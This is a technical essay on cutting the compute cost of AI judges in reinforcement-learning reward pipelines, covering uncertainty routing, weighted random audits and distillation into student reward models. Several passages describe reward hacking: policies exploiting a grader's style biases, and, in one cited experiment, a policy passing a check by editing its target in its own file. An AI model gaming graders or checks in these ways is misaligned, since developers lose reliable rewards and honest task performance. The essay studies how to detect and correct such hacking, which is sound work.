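E-GRM was solving problems in that test, so the savings may be different when it judges answers. Agreement between repeated verdicts is also weak evidence that they are unbiased, because a judge can make the same error on every call, as Yang, Hou and Yang found.

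Using confidence to decide when to skip reasoning has a similar weakness. Of the 5,687 immediate verdicts that Wu and colleagues' 8B judge accepted, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of them. This error rate is low, but the benchmark answers didn't come from a policy trained against this judge. If long or well-formatted answers make the judge confident, a policy can learn to write them, and the program will skip the reasoning that might have corrected the bias.

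A judge can also reason about only some judgements, chosen in advance. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge marks a weighted rubric and reasons about every criterion except those with a weight of 1 or 2. Preliminary trials showed no noticeable loss in reward quality. A policy may still learn to exploit the judge's errors on these minor criteria, but each criterion can change the reward only slightly. Even with less reasoning, serving the judge took 16 GPUs, as many as training the policy.

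## Judging only some of the rollouts

A training program can score every rollout with a model that uses less compute than the debiased judge, such as a scalar reward model, and send only some rollouts to the judge. It can pick those at random, so that each rollout has the same probability p of being sent, or pick the ones on which the first model is least certain. Random choice makes no assumption about where the first model is wrong. Choosing by uncertainty can focus the judge on likely errors, but only if the first model is uncertain when it is wrong.

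### Mixing two graders in one group

The simplest program replaces the substitute model's score with the judge's score wherever it has one. This distorts the advantages when the two use different scales. Suppose the substitute gives all eight rollouts in a group a 6, and the judge, which would give each of them a 4, scores only one. That rollout is now 1.75 points below the group mean. GRPO divides this gap by the group's standard deviation, which gives an advantage of −2.65, so the policy learns to avoid an answer that was as good as the others.

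If the program picks rollouts at random, such penalties fall equally on all kinds of answer and only add noise. But when it picks them by the low-compute model's uncertainty and the judge is the stricter grader, the policy gets more reward by writing answers that make that model confident, because those answers never reach the judge.

Sending whole groups to one grader or the other solves the problem of scale but leaves most of the bias. In the first section's example, a two-point bonus for bullet points moved the second rollout from one point below the group mean to half a point above it. If the cheap model gives that bonus and the judge grades 10% of such groups, the rollout averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 points above the mean, so the policy still learns to use bullet points. The judge would have to grade more than a third of the groups to bring that average below zero.

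### A correction for random subsets

The program can remove the bias by giving the judged rollouts extra weight. If c is the cheap score, j is the judge's score, and z is 1 for a judged rollout and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

$$\tilde r = c + \frac{z}{p}\,(j - c)$$

Since z equals 1 with probability p, z/p averages 1, and the whole expression averages c + (j − c) = j. So the policy gets the judge's score on average, however biased the substitute model is.

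For the second rollout, c = 7 and j = 5. With p = 0.1, its reward is 7 nine times in ten and 7 + 10 × (−2) = −13 one time in ten, which averages to 5. The price is noise. The variance of z/p is (1 − p)/p, so the correction adds a variance of

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,(j-c)^2$$

At p = 0.1, this variance is nine times the squared disagreement. For the second rollout it is 36, which gives a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with 1.22 for the judge's scores across the whole group.

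The noise is zero for rollouts on which the substitute model and the judge agree, so it helps to put their scores on the same scale first. If the judge gives every answer two points less than the substitute model does, every rollout gets this noise, even though a constant difference would otherwise cancel within the group. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also multiplies the substitute model's score by an adjustable weight in its version of the formula. Any fixed weight keeps the result unbiased, and a well-chosen one lowers the variance.

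The correction comes from a statistical method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines a small set of measurements with many machine-learning predictions to estimate quantities such as averages, without any assumption about the predictions' accuracy. A policy update is also an average, taken over rollouts, so the same idea applies to training. Statisticians call the score that takes less compute in such a formula a control variate. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) applies one to policy training, combining many runs in an approximate environment that takes little compute with a few in an accurate one. The estimate stays unbiased there too, and its variance falls whenever the two environments' results are correlated.

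### When the noise is worth it

Judging fewer rollouts frees compute for training on more of them, which averages out the noise. Suppose the policy takes one unit of compute per rollout, the cheap model takes 0.33, and the judge takes 14, like the most compute-intensive method in the worked example. Let ρ be the correlation between the cheap and expensive scores within a group, after rescaling the cheap scores to fit. If the noise in an update is proportional to the variance of the rewards, the compute needed to reach a given level of noise is proportional to

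$$(1.33 + 14p)\left(1 + (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

Judging every rollout, with no cheap model, takes 15 on the same scale.

| Correlation ρ | Best share of rollouts to judge | Compute for the same noise, compared with judging all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 34% |

The saving depends heavily on how well the cheap model ranks rollouts from the same policy, and also on how much compute the judge uses. At a correlation of 0.8, judging a random subset of rollouts saves nothing unless the judge uses at least 2.5 times as much compute as the policy, so a developer with a plain pointwise judge should judge every rollout.

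### The corrected reward in real training runs

GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the correction. When the second rollout in the example gets −13, the group's standard deviation rises to about 6.5, so the rollout's advantage is only −2.6. When the judge scores neither of the rollouts with bullet points, the second rollout's advantage is +0.58. Its average advantage over all the cases is +0.25, so the policy would still learn to use bullet points, whereas the judge's own scores would give −0.82. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the average is exactly right.

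Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved both results in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and tested the corrected reward in training. Their low-compute grader was an automatic check that a policy could cheat, and a stricter check stood in for the judge. In one environment, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter policy had to reach a target number by arithmetic but could pass the low-compute check by changing the target in its own file. The runs lasted 40 steps and started from a policy that already cheated in about a quarter of its rollouts.

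They ran the stricter check on 28% of the rollouts that passed a less compute-intensive one. The reward was 1.2 for a pass, 0.2 for an honest failure and −0.8 for cheating. Dividing the correction by 0.28 lowered the reward for detected cheating to −5.94. Cheating fell below 1% of rollouts in all three runs without the division by the standard deviation, but was still at 19% in the last ten steps of a single run with it.

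Random checks without the 1/p weight did much worse. In a second environment, which used programming problems, Li and colleagues checked a third of the passing rollouts at random and gave a fixed penalty to those caught cheating. Cheating ended at 46% to 56% of rollouts, about the same as the 53% with no checks.

The corrected reward stopped the cheating but lowered accuracy. On new Countdown-Code problems, policies trained with it scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than policies trained with targeted checks on the same budget. The gap was 8.0 to 11.5 points for a version that corrects the advantages of whole groups, which stays unbiased even with GRPO's division. Checking every passing rollout gave about the same accuracy as the targeted checks. Since both corrections are designed to give the same average update as checking everything, Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy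 to noise and to how the corrections allocate the checks.

The targeted method checked whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest rollouts passed. A rollout that passes by cheating in such a group gets a large advantage because most of the others failed, so catching it changes the update most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a similar criterion to decide which training labels to buy, choosing those that are probably wrong and whose correction would change the advantages most. Neither method is unbiased. With a budget of 10%, rather than 20% or 33%, the targeted checks failed on the programming problems, and 40% to 45% of rollouts still cheated at the end.

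These results suggest that a developer with an AI judge would do better to check a quarter of the rollouts than a tenth, and to leave out the division by the standard deviation. They may understate the difficulty, because the stricter check was reliable and an AI judge makes errors.

### Sending uncertain pairs to the judge

Xu and colleagues paired DeepSeek-R1, the judge, with a reward model that takes little compute. The reward model, built from Llama-3.1-8B, reads two answers together and outputs the difference in their rewards. They trained it on 6,766 pairs of answers labeled with human preferences, using each pair in both orders.

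They chose a pairwise model because the uncertainty of a pointwise one is hard to define. Human preferences show only which of two answers to a prompt is better, so adding five points to the score of every answer to that prompt fits the data equally well. Two pointwise models can therefore give the same answer different scores without any uncertainty about which answer is better.

A reward model can be unsure because two answers are almost equally good or because the pair is unlike its training data. A stronger judge helps little with near-ties, so Xu and colleagues measured only unfamiliarity. The model turns each pair into a list of features φ, and a matrix Σ, computed from the training pairs, records which combinations of features the training data covered poorly. The uncertainty is

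$$u = \sqrt{1 + s\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where s is a fixed scaling factor. A pair that resembles the training data has a u close to 1. If u exceeds a threshold, between 1.3 and 1.45 in most tests, the program sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1. This needs only one model and no repeated samples.

On the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, they compared this rule with sending the same number of pairs at random.

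| Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Time, by uncertainty | Time, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 recovered about two-thirds of the possible gain in accuracy, but it took 49% of the time needed to judge every pair. The uncertain pairs were harder, and DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge them, so a budget based only on the number of calls would be too low. For a given amount of time, choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random, with 90.6% against 89.1% in about 540 seconds. The service that ran DeepSeek-R1 accepted only 200 requests per minute, which accounts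 for most of the 1,113 seconds needed to judge every pair, so these ratios could be different on a developer's own GPUs.

Xu and colleagues then used the system to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. With 18% of pairs chosen by uncertainty and sent to the judge, the model won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It won 28.5% with about the same share chosen at random, 28.1% with the reward model alone and 24.5% before training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, the scores in the same order were 26.5%, 26.0%, 25.4% and 22.3%.

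These differences are small. When only 6% of pairs, chosen at random, went to the judge, the policy scored 26.5% on Arena-Hard, worse than with no judge. That drop could be due to chance, and if so, the 1.7-point gain from routing could be too. No run used the judge on every pair, so it isn't clear how much of the judge's benefit the policy got.

Mixing the judge's verdicts with the reward model's scores may also have done some harm. The reward model outputs log-odds, and the program converts a win under DeepSeek-R1 into log-odds for a probability close to 1. If that probability were 99%, the win would count as 4.6, while a pair that the reward model rates at 70% counts as 0.85. The few pairs sent to the judge could therefore outweigh the others in the advantages, even when the real difference in quality was small.

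*Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving both graders the same two rewards, +1 and −1. The policy proposed changes to machine-learning programs, and the compute-heavy check was to run the changed program. A critic model that needed less compute predicted 16 times whether each change would help. If at most three predictions differed from the majority, the method used the majority verdict. Otherwise, it ran the experiment.

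Only 36% of the proposals needed an experiment, so a budget of 10,000 experiments lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. A 9-billion-parameter policy trained this way had an average benchmark score of 25.2, compared with 19.6 for one whose proposals were all tested. This comparison leaves out the compute for the critic's 16 predictions per proposal, which would matter more with an AI judge than with experiments that train whole models.

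### Errors the cheap model is sure about

Routing by uncertainty can't correct errors that the reward model makes with high confidence. A reward model that has learned to favour bullet points may rate the answer that has them as better with full confidence, so the pair never goes to the judge, and each update makes such answers more common. In a benchmark test by Bai and colleagues, the threshold missed about 30% of the critic's errors. The judge in the previous section that reasons only when its confidence is low has the same weakness.

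RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which style favours the worse answer, show how much this matters. Xu and colleagues sent 26.7% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| RM-Bench pairs | No judge | Sent at random | Sent by uncertainty | All judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2% | 89.4% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 91.3% |
| Hard | 44.9% | 54.0% | 56.9% | 78.9% |

On the easy pairs, selecting by uncertainty recovered 62% of the possible gain and selecting at random recovered 32%. On the hard pairs, the figures were 35% and 27%. Selecting by uncertainty was therefore much better than random selection at finding ordinary errors, but only slightly better at finding errors caused by style. Most of its overall gain came from mathematics and code, where the reward model was weak.

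Sending confident errors to the judge helps only if the judge doesn't make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often the judge does make them. A decision model reads an answer and a rubric and outputs a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text. The study compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It used 5,003 human-labelled judgements covering essays, chemistry answers, medical advice and dialogue.

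The language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Jev judged the whole collection for about six cents. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than a language-model judge in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets. The three judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges' errors were independent of Jev's, the share would have been about 50%. For the Decider, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. The share for Jev's errors barely changed with more reasoning (97%) or with larger models from the same companies (95%).

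They also simulated cascades, which keep the decision model's verdict when it is confident and send the other cases to a language-model judge. A cascade can be more accurate than the judge alone only where the decision model is confidently right and the judge is wrong, and such cases were rare. With the three original judges, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human labels to pick the best threshold. But a cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost on seven of nine datasets with Jev and on six with the Decider.

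These results weaken the objection to uncertainty routing, because the judge would have corrected few of the confident errors that were never sent to it. They also weaken the case for using the judge, because an error that both graders share stays in the reward whichever rollouts the program sends to the judge. Choosing rollouts at random and applying the 1/p correction only reproduces the judge's own bias.

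Two features of the test limit what it implies for training. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of these may not be errors. The answers also didn't come from a policy trained against Jev. Such training would push the policy toward answers that Jev in particular overrates, and the judges might well not share those errors. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, DeepSeek-R1 was right far more often than the reward model, so the two graders clearly made different errors there.

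### Random audits alongside routing

A developer can reduce the risk of confident errors by also sending a random sample of the confident rollouts to the judge. Some outside check of this kind is necessary. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a training run's record of prompts, answers and rewards from the judge's cheaper substitute looks the same whether the rewarded answers were right or wrong, so no monitor that relies only on that record can guarantee finding the errors.

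One test of audits used a small task in which the policy had to replace the digits in a sequence. The simple check looked only at the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. When random audits covered a quarter of the passing answers, 95.2% were correct, and full auditing raised this to 97.2%. However, the audits revealed the true answer, which an AI judge can't always do.

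The two rules for choosing rollouts can be combined in one unbiased reward. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) prioritized cases on which a model was uncertain and still obtained valid estimates. In training, each rollout would get its own probability π of going to the judge, and 1/π would replace 1/p as the weight. Every π must be above zero, because if a strict threshold excludes rollouts with confident predictions, no weight can correct the errors in those predictions.

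Suppose the judge can grade 10% of the rollouts. The program sends each rollout in the least certain tenth to the judge with a probability of 55%, and each of the others with a probability of 5%. If the two graders differ by two points on an uncertain rollout, the added variance is 3.3, compared with 36 if every rollout had a 10% chance of being sent. If they differ by the same amount on a rollout the cheap model is confident about, the added variance is 76. The scheme therefore reduces noise if most disagreements are among the uncertain rollouts, and increases it if the cheap model is often confidently wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns of the same problem when uncertainty scores are poor. *OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) reduces this problem by learning from data how strongly the selection should depend on the scores.

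Another option is to use audits only to measure a bias, which takes far fewer calls than correcting each reward. In the worked example, judging a random 1% of the 4,096 rollouts in a step gives 41 verdicts. Suppose half of those answers have bullet points, and the difference between the two graders' scores otherwise has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The estimated bonus for bullet points then has a standard error of about 0.37 points, so a two-point bonus would be clear from a single step.

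A smaller bias takes longer to find, and rarer audits lengthen the delay. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a program that had to certify that a model's error rate on mathematics problems stayed below a limit. Checking a random 10% of rounds would cut an AI judge's time from 6,320 seconds to 630, but certification took ten times as many rounds. A training run with thousands of rollouts per step can usually tolerate that delay. Someone still has to think of comparing answers with and without bullet points, unless the developer retrains the cheap model on the audited rollouts and lets it learn the difference.

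## Training a cheap reward model on the expensive judge's verdicts

A developer can also keep the debiased judge out of the training loop altogether. The judge labels a set of answers before training starts, a much cheaper model learns to predict those labels, and the cheaper model then supplies every reward. This is distillation, with the judge as the teacher and the cheaper model as the student. It has four steps:

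1. The developer samples two or more answers per prompt, mostly from the policy as it stands before reinforcement learning.
2. The judge labels each answer or pair once, with every correction the developer wants to pay for, such as both orders, three judges and a chain of reasoning.
3. The student trains on these labels, and the developer checks its predictions on answers it hasn't seen.
4. During reinforcement learning, the student scores every rollout and the program makes no judge calls.

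Training a reward model on the judge's verdicts makes the number of judge calls depend on the number of labels rather than the number of rollouts. Later runs on similar prompts can reuse the reward model.

### What the student can be

The model trained on the judge's verdicts is usually a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, collected nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts and had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of them in both orders, with reasoning. Comparing all 36 pairs for a prompt this way takes 72 judge calls. A reward model scores each of the nine answers once, and the training program can then compare all 36 pairs by subtracting their scores.

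A student model that outputs a single number can also learn to predict a grade. In *Thinking with DistilQwen*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one for verbosity and one for difficulty, to predict much larger models' ratings of a chain of reasoning. They did this to avoid running the large models during GRPO.

A probe needs even less training. A frozen language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a small classifier turns its internal activations into a probability. With a linear classifier this is

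$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the list of activations at the last token, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only w and b. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used somewhat larger probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting its own false claims. The teacher was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and the probes cost about one-ninetieth as much per rewarded answer. The program still called a language-model judge to check that each answer was legible and on topic.

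Prasad and colleagues argue that a probe's small capacity is an advantage because it can only combine features the language model already has. A large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new answers. The resulting system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the policy making fewer false claims. The other 48 came from corrections the system triggered while the policy was answering.

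The third option is a small generative judge, which learns to write the teacher's reasoning as well as its verdict. It takes more compute per rollout than the other two because it generates tokens.

### RLAIF and direct judging

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of the whole procedure by Google researchers. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's preferences replace those of human annotators. The judge was PaLM 2 L, and both the reward model trained on its verdicts and the policy came from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. The main task was summarising Reddit posts.

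For each pair of summaries, the judge wrote a short explanation, and the program then read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. It repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the two results into a soft label p, the probability that summary X is better than summary Y. The student learned to match p by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\,p \log \sigma(r_X - r_Y) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_Y - r_X)$$

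where r is the student's score for each summary. For a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when X leads by about 0.4 points, and for a label of 0.95 when X leads by about 2.9. A soft label therefore tells the student how strong the preference is. *RM-Distiller* (2026) notes that developers usually keep only a binary label, which discards this information.

Because the loss is linear in p, the earlier argument for judging each pair once, in random order, also applies to labeling. With the same number of judge calls, a developer could label 200,000 pairs once instead of 100,000 pairs twice, and cover more prompts.

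RLAIF worked about as well as training on human preferences. Annotators preferred summaries from the RLAIF policy to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. They had no preference between the two trained policies.

Lee and colleagues then tested training without the student reward model. In this method, direct-RLAIF, the judge scores each summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the expected score. They used PaLM 2 XS as the judge and compared the result with a policy trained with a student of the same size that had learned from PaLM 2 XS's labels. Annotators preferred the directly judged policy 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length.

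They offer two explanations. Distillation may lose some of the judge's information, and the student may become less accurate as the policy's answers grow less like the early ones it learned from.

Their other measurements are some evidence against the first explanation. The small judge agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of pairs, while the student trained on its labels agreed on 66.4%. The two were tested on different sets of pairs, but the judge's set should have been easier because it contained only cases where annotators had been confident. A student can be more accurate than its teacher when the teacher's errors are partly random, because training on many labels averages out some of those errors.

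The format of the verdicts may also have contributed. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, so many of its averaged labels can't have carried much information about quality. The direct judge avoided this problem by scoring one summary at a time. PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders for only 18% of pairs, so it would have given the student better labels to learn from. No run used PaLM 2 L as a direct judge, so the 60% result is weak evidence of how much a developer loses by distilling a strong, debiased judge.

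### When the student goes stale

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats staleness as a statistical problem. The student's training finds the best fit to answers that the starting policy tends to write, and this is generally not the best fit to the answers of a later policy. The proposed remedy reuses the old labels. Every k updates, the program retrains the student and weights each old answer y to prompt x by how much more likely it has become,

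$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that each version of the policy gives to the answer. This improved results on summaries and chatbot answers without any new judge calls.

However, reweighting can let a few answers dominate the retraining. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if the new policy makes each token of an 800-token answer just 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 2,900. Reweighting also can't teach the student about answers that the starting policy never wrote, such as those that use a new trick to get a high score from the student.

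For those, the judge has to label new rollouts. The policy has already generated them, so the only extra work is the judging, and random audits like those in the previous section already provide some of the labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) goes further than periodic relabelling, with a reward model that trains on fresh samples at every iteration before it scores the rest.

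Frequent updates can also make the student much less accurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward model with simple continuous updates soon fell to nearly chance accuracy, and the policy trained with it ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Updates helped only when the training procedure balanced them. It would therefore make sense to test each new version of the student on recent rollouts and keep the old one if the new one agrees less often with the judge.

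### The break-even point

Distillation saves compute if labelling and training the student take less than the student saves during the run. Suppose the developer buys L labels at a cost of c_L each and spends T on sampling answers and training the student. If judging a rollout directly costs c_J and scoring it with the student costs c_S, the student pays for itself after

$$R^{*} = \frac{L\,c_L + T}{c_J - c_S}$$

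rollouts.

In the worked example, the most compute-intensive method makes 86 million judge calls. The developer could instead label 100,000 pairs, slightly more than the 92,000 in the summary data that Lee and colleagues used. Each label would take six calls, because three reasoning judges each compare the pair in both orders. The whole set would take 600,000 calls, or 0.7% of the 86 million.

The rest of the process also takes little compute. Each of the six calls takes 7,000N operations, so the labels take 4.2 billion N. Sampling 200,000 answers takes 0.5 billion N, and one pass of training on them takes 1.6 billion N for a student with 8 billion parameters. The total is 6.3 billion N. The student then processes 1,300 tokens per rollout, which takes 2,600N instead of the 147,000N of direct judging and so saves 144,400N. The break-even point is therefore about 43,500 rollouts, or 11 of the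 run's 1,000 steps. If prefix caching lowers direct judging to 8 times the policy's compute, the break-even point moves to 19 steps.

If the judges label 100,000 pairs before training and another 100,000 every 100 steps, the ten rounds of labelling take 6 million calls, still only 7% of the original number.

| Source of the rewards | Judge calls | Reward compute ÷ policy compute | Judge fees at GPT-5 prices |
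|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased judges for every comparison | 86 million | 14 | $1,130,000 |
| Student, labels bought once | 0.6 million | 0.4 | $7,900 |
| Student, new labels every 100 steps | 6 million | 1.6 | $79,000 |

A developer worried about staleness can therefore relabel often. In this example, relabelling takes less compute than direct judging as long as the rounds are more than about ten steps apart. Smaller rounds would reduce the compute further. With 10,000 new pairs in each of the nine later rounds, the whole run would need 1.1 million calls.

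The first set of labels can go through a discounted batch service. This is harder in later rounds, because training must either pause until the labels arrive or continue with the old student.

The advantage depends on how much compute the alternative uses. A plain pointwise judge without reasoning uses 3,400N per rollout, only 800N more than the student. Against that judge, the student would need 7.9 million rollouts, almost two full runs, to make up the same 6.3 billion N. A developer might still want the student for its better labels, but not to save compute.

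Most projects involve more than one run, which favours distillation. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a fact-checking model with a 32-billion-parameter judge, which used more compute than any other part of training. A run on about 5,000 claims took roughly 48 hours on four GPUs. The paper reports at least 11 such runs and mentions other experiments that the team skipped because they needed too much compute. One set of the judge's verdicts could have trained a student model to do the scoring in all of them.

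Each label serves many rollouts, so a better label is usually worth paying for. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that their first labels, at ¥0.32 per prompt, matched human preferences only 58.6% of the time, and 48.1% on multiple-choice questions. After training, human evaluators preferred the policy's answers more often, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points, mostly because of factual errors. When the judge also checked answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against known solutions, the price rose to ¥0.35 and label accuracy to 68.4%. A policy trained on these labels and some extra safety data had a satisfactory rate 2.1 points above the starting model's. With 240 test prompts, these changes correspond to 11 fewer satisfactory answers and 5 more, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

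Replacing the judge model with programs, rather than with a weaker model, can also make labels cheaper. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) used 80 small programs written by a language model to label 20,000 pairs, for about one-fiftieth of the price of using GPT-4. Reward models with 3 billion parameters trained on these labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's labels. In the worked example, labels are already a minor expense, so this saving would matter mainly if relabelling were frequent.

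### A probe trained on 500 answers

The labelled set can be far smaller than 100,000 pairs. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mark 500 answers to science questions against question-specific rubrics, which produced 3,766 verdicts on single criteria for about $2.43. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B to predict these verdicts. During GRPO, the reward was the weighted average of the probe's probabilities for all the criteria.

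An experiment compared the probe with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that wrote a verdict for each criterion. Each rewarded the same 4-billion-parameter policy for 800 steps, with 32 rollouts per step.

| | 1.7B probe | 8B generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Elapsed time of the run | 8.9 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Final score of the policy (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

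The generative judge used 10.7 times as much judging time as the reward model, partly because it has 4.7 times as many parameters. Its run took only 1.26 times as long, because many judge calls ran in parallel and the policy's work took the same time in both runs.

The difference in final scores is weaker evidence because it rests on 100 test questions and one run per method, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the judge). GPT-4o also graded the final policies. The probe, unlike the 8B judge, was trained to imitate GPT-4o, so the policy trained with the probe may have scored higher partly because it learned what GPT-4o in particular rewards.

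No run used GPT-4o as the reward, so the comparison can't show what distillation lost. At the same price per label as the probe's training labels, having GPT-4o mark all 25,600 rollouts would have cost about $124. After 16 steps, the cost of using GPT-4o would have matched the cost of the probe's labels.

More accurate students did not always train better policies. On a fixed set of answers, a probe on Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4o's verdicts better than the 1.7B probe, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails) of 0.864 against 0.835. But the policy trained with the 8B probe reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of rollouts from late in that run and found almost identical rewards within each group, which gives GRPO little training signal. Lee and colleagues similarly found that a student trained on labels from a simple prompt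 agreed with humans more often than one trained on labels with reasoning (77.9% against 74.2%), yet produced a worse policy. A developer choosing between students should therefore check how well each one separates rollouts within a group and, if possible, do a short training run with each.

The 1.7B probe's F1 score also fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when Xie and colleagues added answers from two unfamiliar language models to the test set. The new answers may simply be harder to judge, but a policy that changes a lot during training could cause a similar drop.

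### An open judge for computer-use agents

Judging agents is more expensive because each judge call contains several screenshots and a long record of actions. Sun and colleagues found that judging the 1,019 agent runs in *OSReward* once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, and $45 with GPT-5.5. They calculated that a modest training run of 200 updates, with 256 rollouts each, needs 51,200 verdicts. That would cost at least $4,000 with Opus and about $2,300 with GPT-5.5.

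Sun and colleagues trained two small generative judges, called OS-Shepherd, with 9 and 35 billion parameters. Several strong models first judged a large collection of agent runs, with different numbers of screenshots. Sun and colleagues kept the roughly 85% of runs on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. The small judges learned to reproduce the reasoning and verdict of one judge that agreed with the majority. A second stage used GRPO on cases that the small judges got right only some of the time, to teach them to recognise agents that falsely report success.

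| Judge | Price per pass | Accuracy, full set | Balanced accuracy, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $100 | 89.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 89.5% | 67.0% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before this training | – | 76.7% | 55.9% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to successful and failed runs, so guessing scores 50%. The 9B student closed most of the gap to the best judges on the full set but less than half of it on the hard cases. The filter may be partly responsible, because it removed the runs on which judges disagreed. The filter also can't remove an error that all the judges share.

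At these prices, the student's verdicts for the 51,200 rollouts would cost about $68. The labels required 321,631 judge verdicts, far more than that one run would have. If each label cost as much as a verdict it replaces, the labels would pay for themselves only after about six such runs, not counting the cost of collecting the agent runs and training the student. A laboratory with a single modest run would have spent less by paying for GPT-5.5. But Sun and colleagues released both the data and the models, so other developers can use the student without buying labels.

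## Whether the cheap model keeps the debiasing

Distillation keeps the judge's debiasing for some biases and loses it for others. A scalar student scores one answer at a time, so it can't favour whichever answer comes first. But it can learn to favour bullet points, either because the judge's labels favoured them or because the better answers in its training data happened to have them.

### How a bias gets into the student

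Position bias in the labels mostly becomes noise when the answers are shown in random order. Suppose the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 40% of pairs and picks the better answer in the other 60%. With random order, the better answer wins 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. A student that fits these labels scores the better answer log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points higher, which is too small a lead but in the right direction. Judging every pair in both orders gives the same 80% on average, with less noise. The student therefore keeps the benefit of order swapping without extra calls during reinforcement learning.

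This no longer holds if the order is correlated with the content. Suppose each pair has one answer from the policy and one from an older model, and the program always shows the older model's answer first. When the two answers are equally good, the same judge picks the older model's 70% of the time. The student isn't given the order, so training attributes the gap to whatever distinguishes the two models' texts. If the policy uses bullet points and the older model doesn't, the student learns a penalty of about 0.85 points for bullet points. The policy can then raise its score by dropping them, whereas it couldn't exploit the original position bias. Randomizing the order prevents this without extra compute.

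A student model trained on a judge's labels learns any content bias in them. If the judge raises an answer's score by two points for using bullets, the student that fits the labels best does too. If a panel of judges has reduced the average bonus to half a point, the student learns that smaller bonus instead. Extra labels make the student reproduce the bonus more precisely, but don't reduce it.

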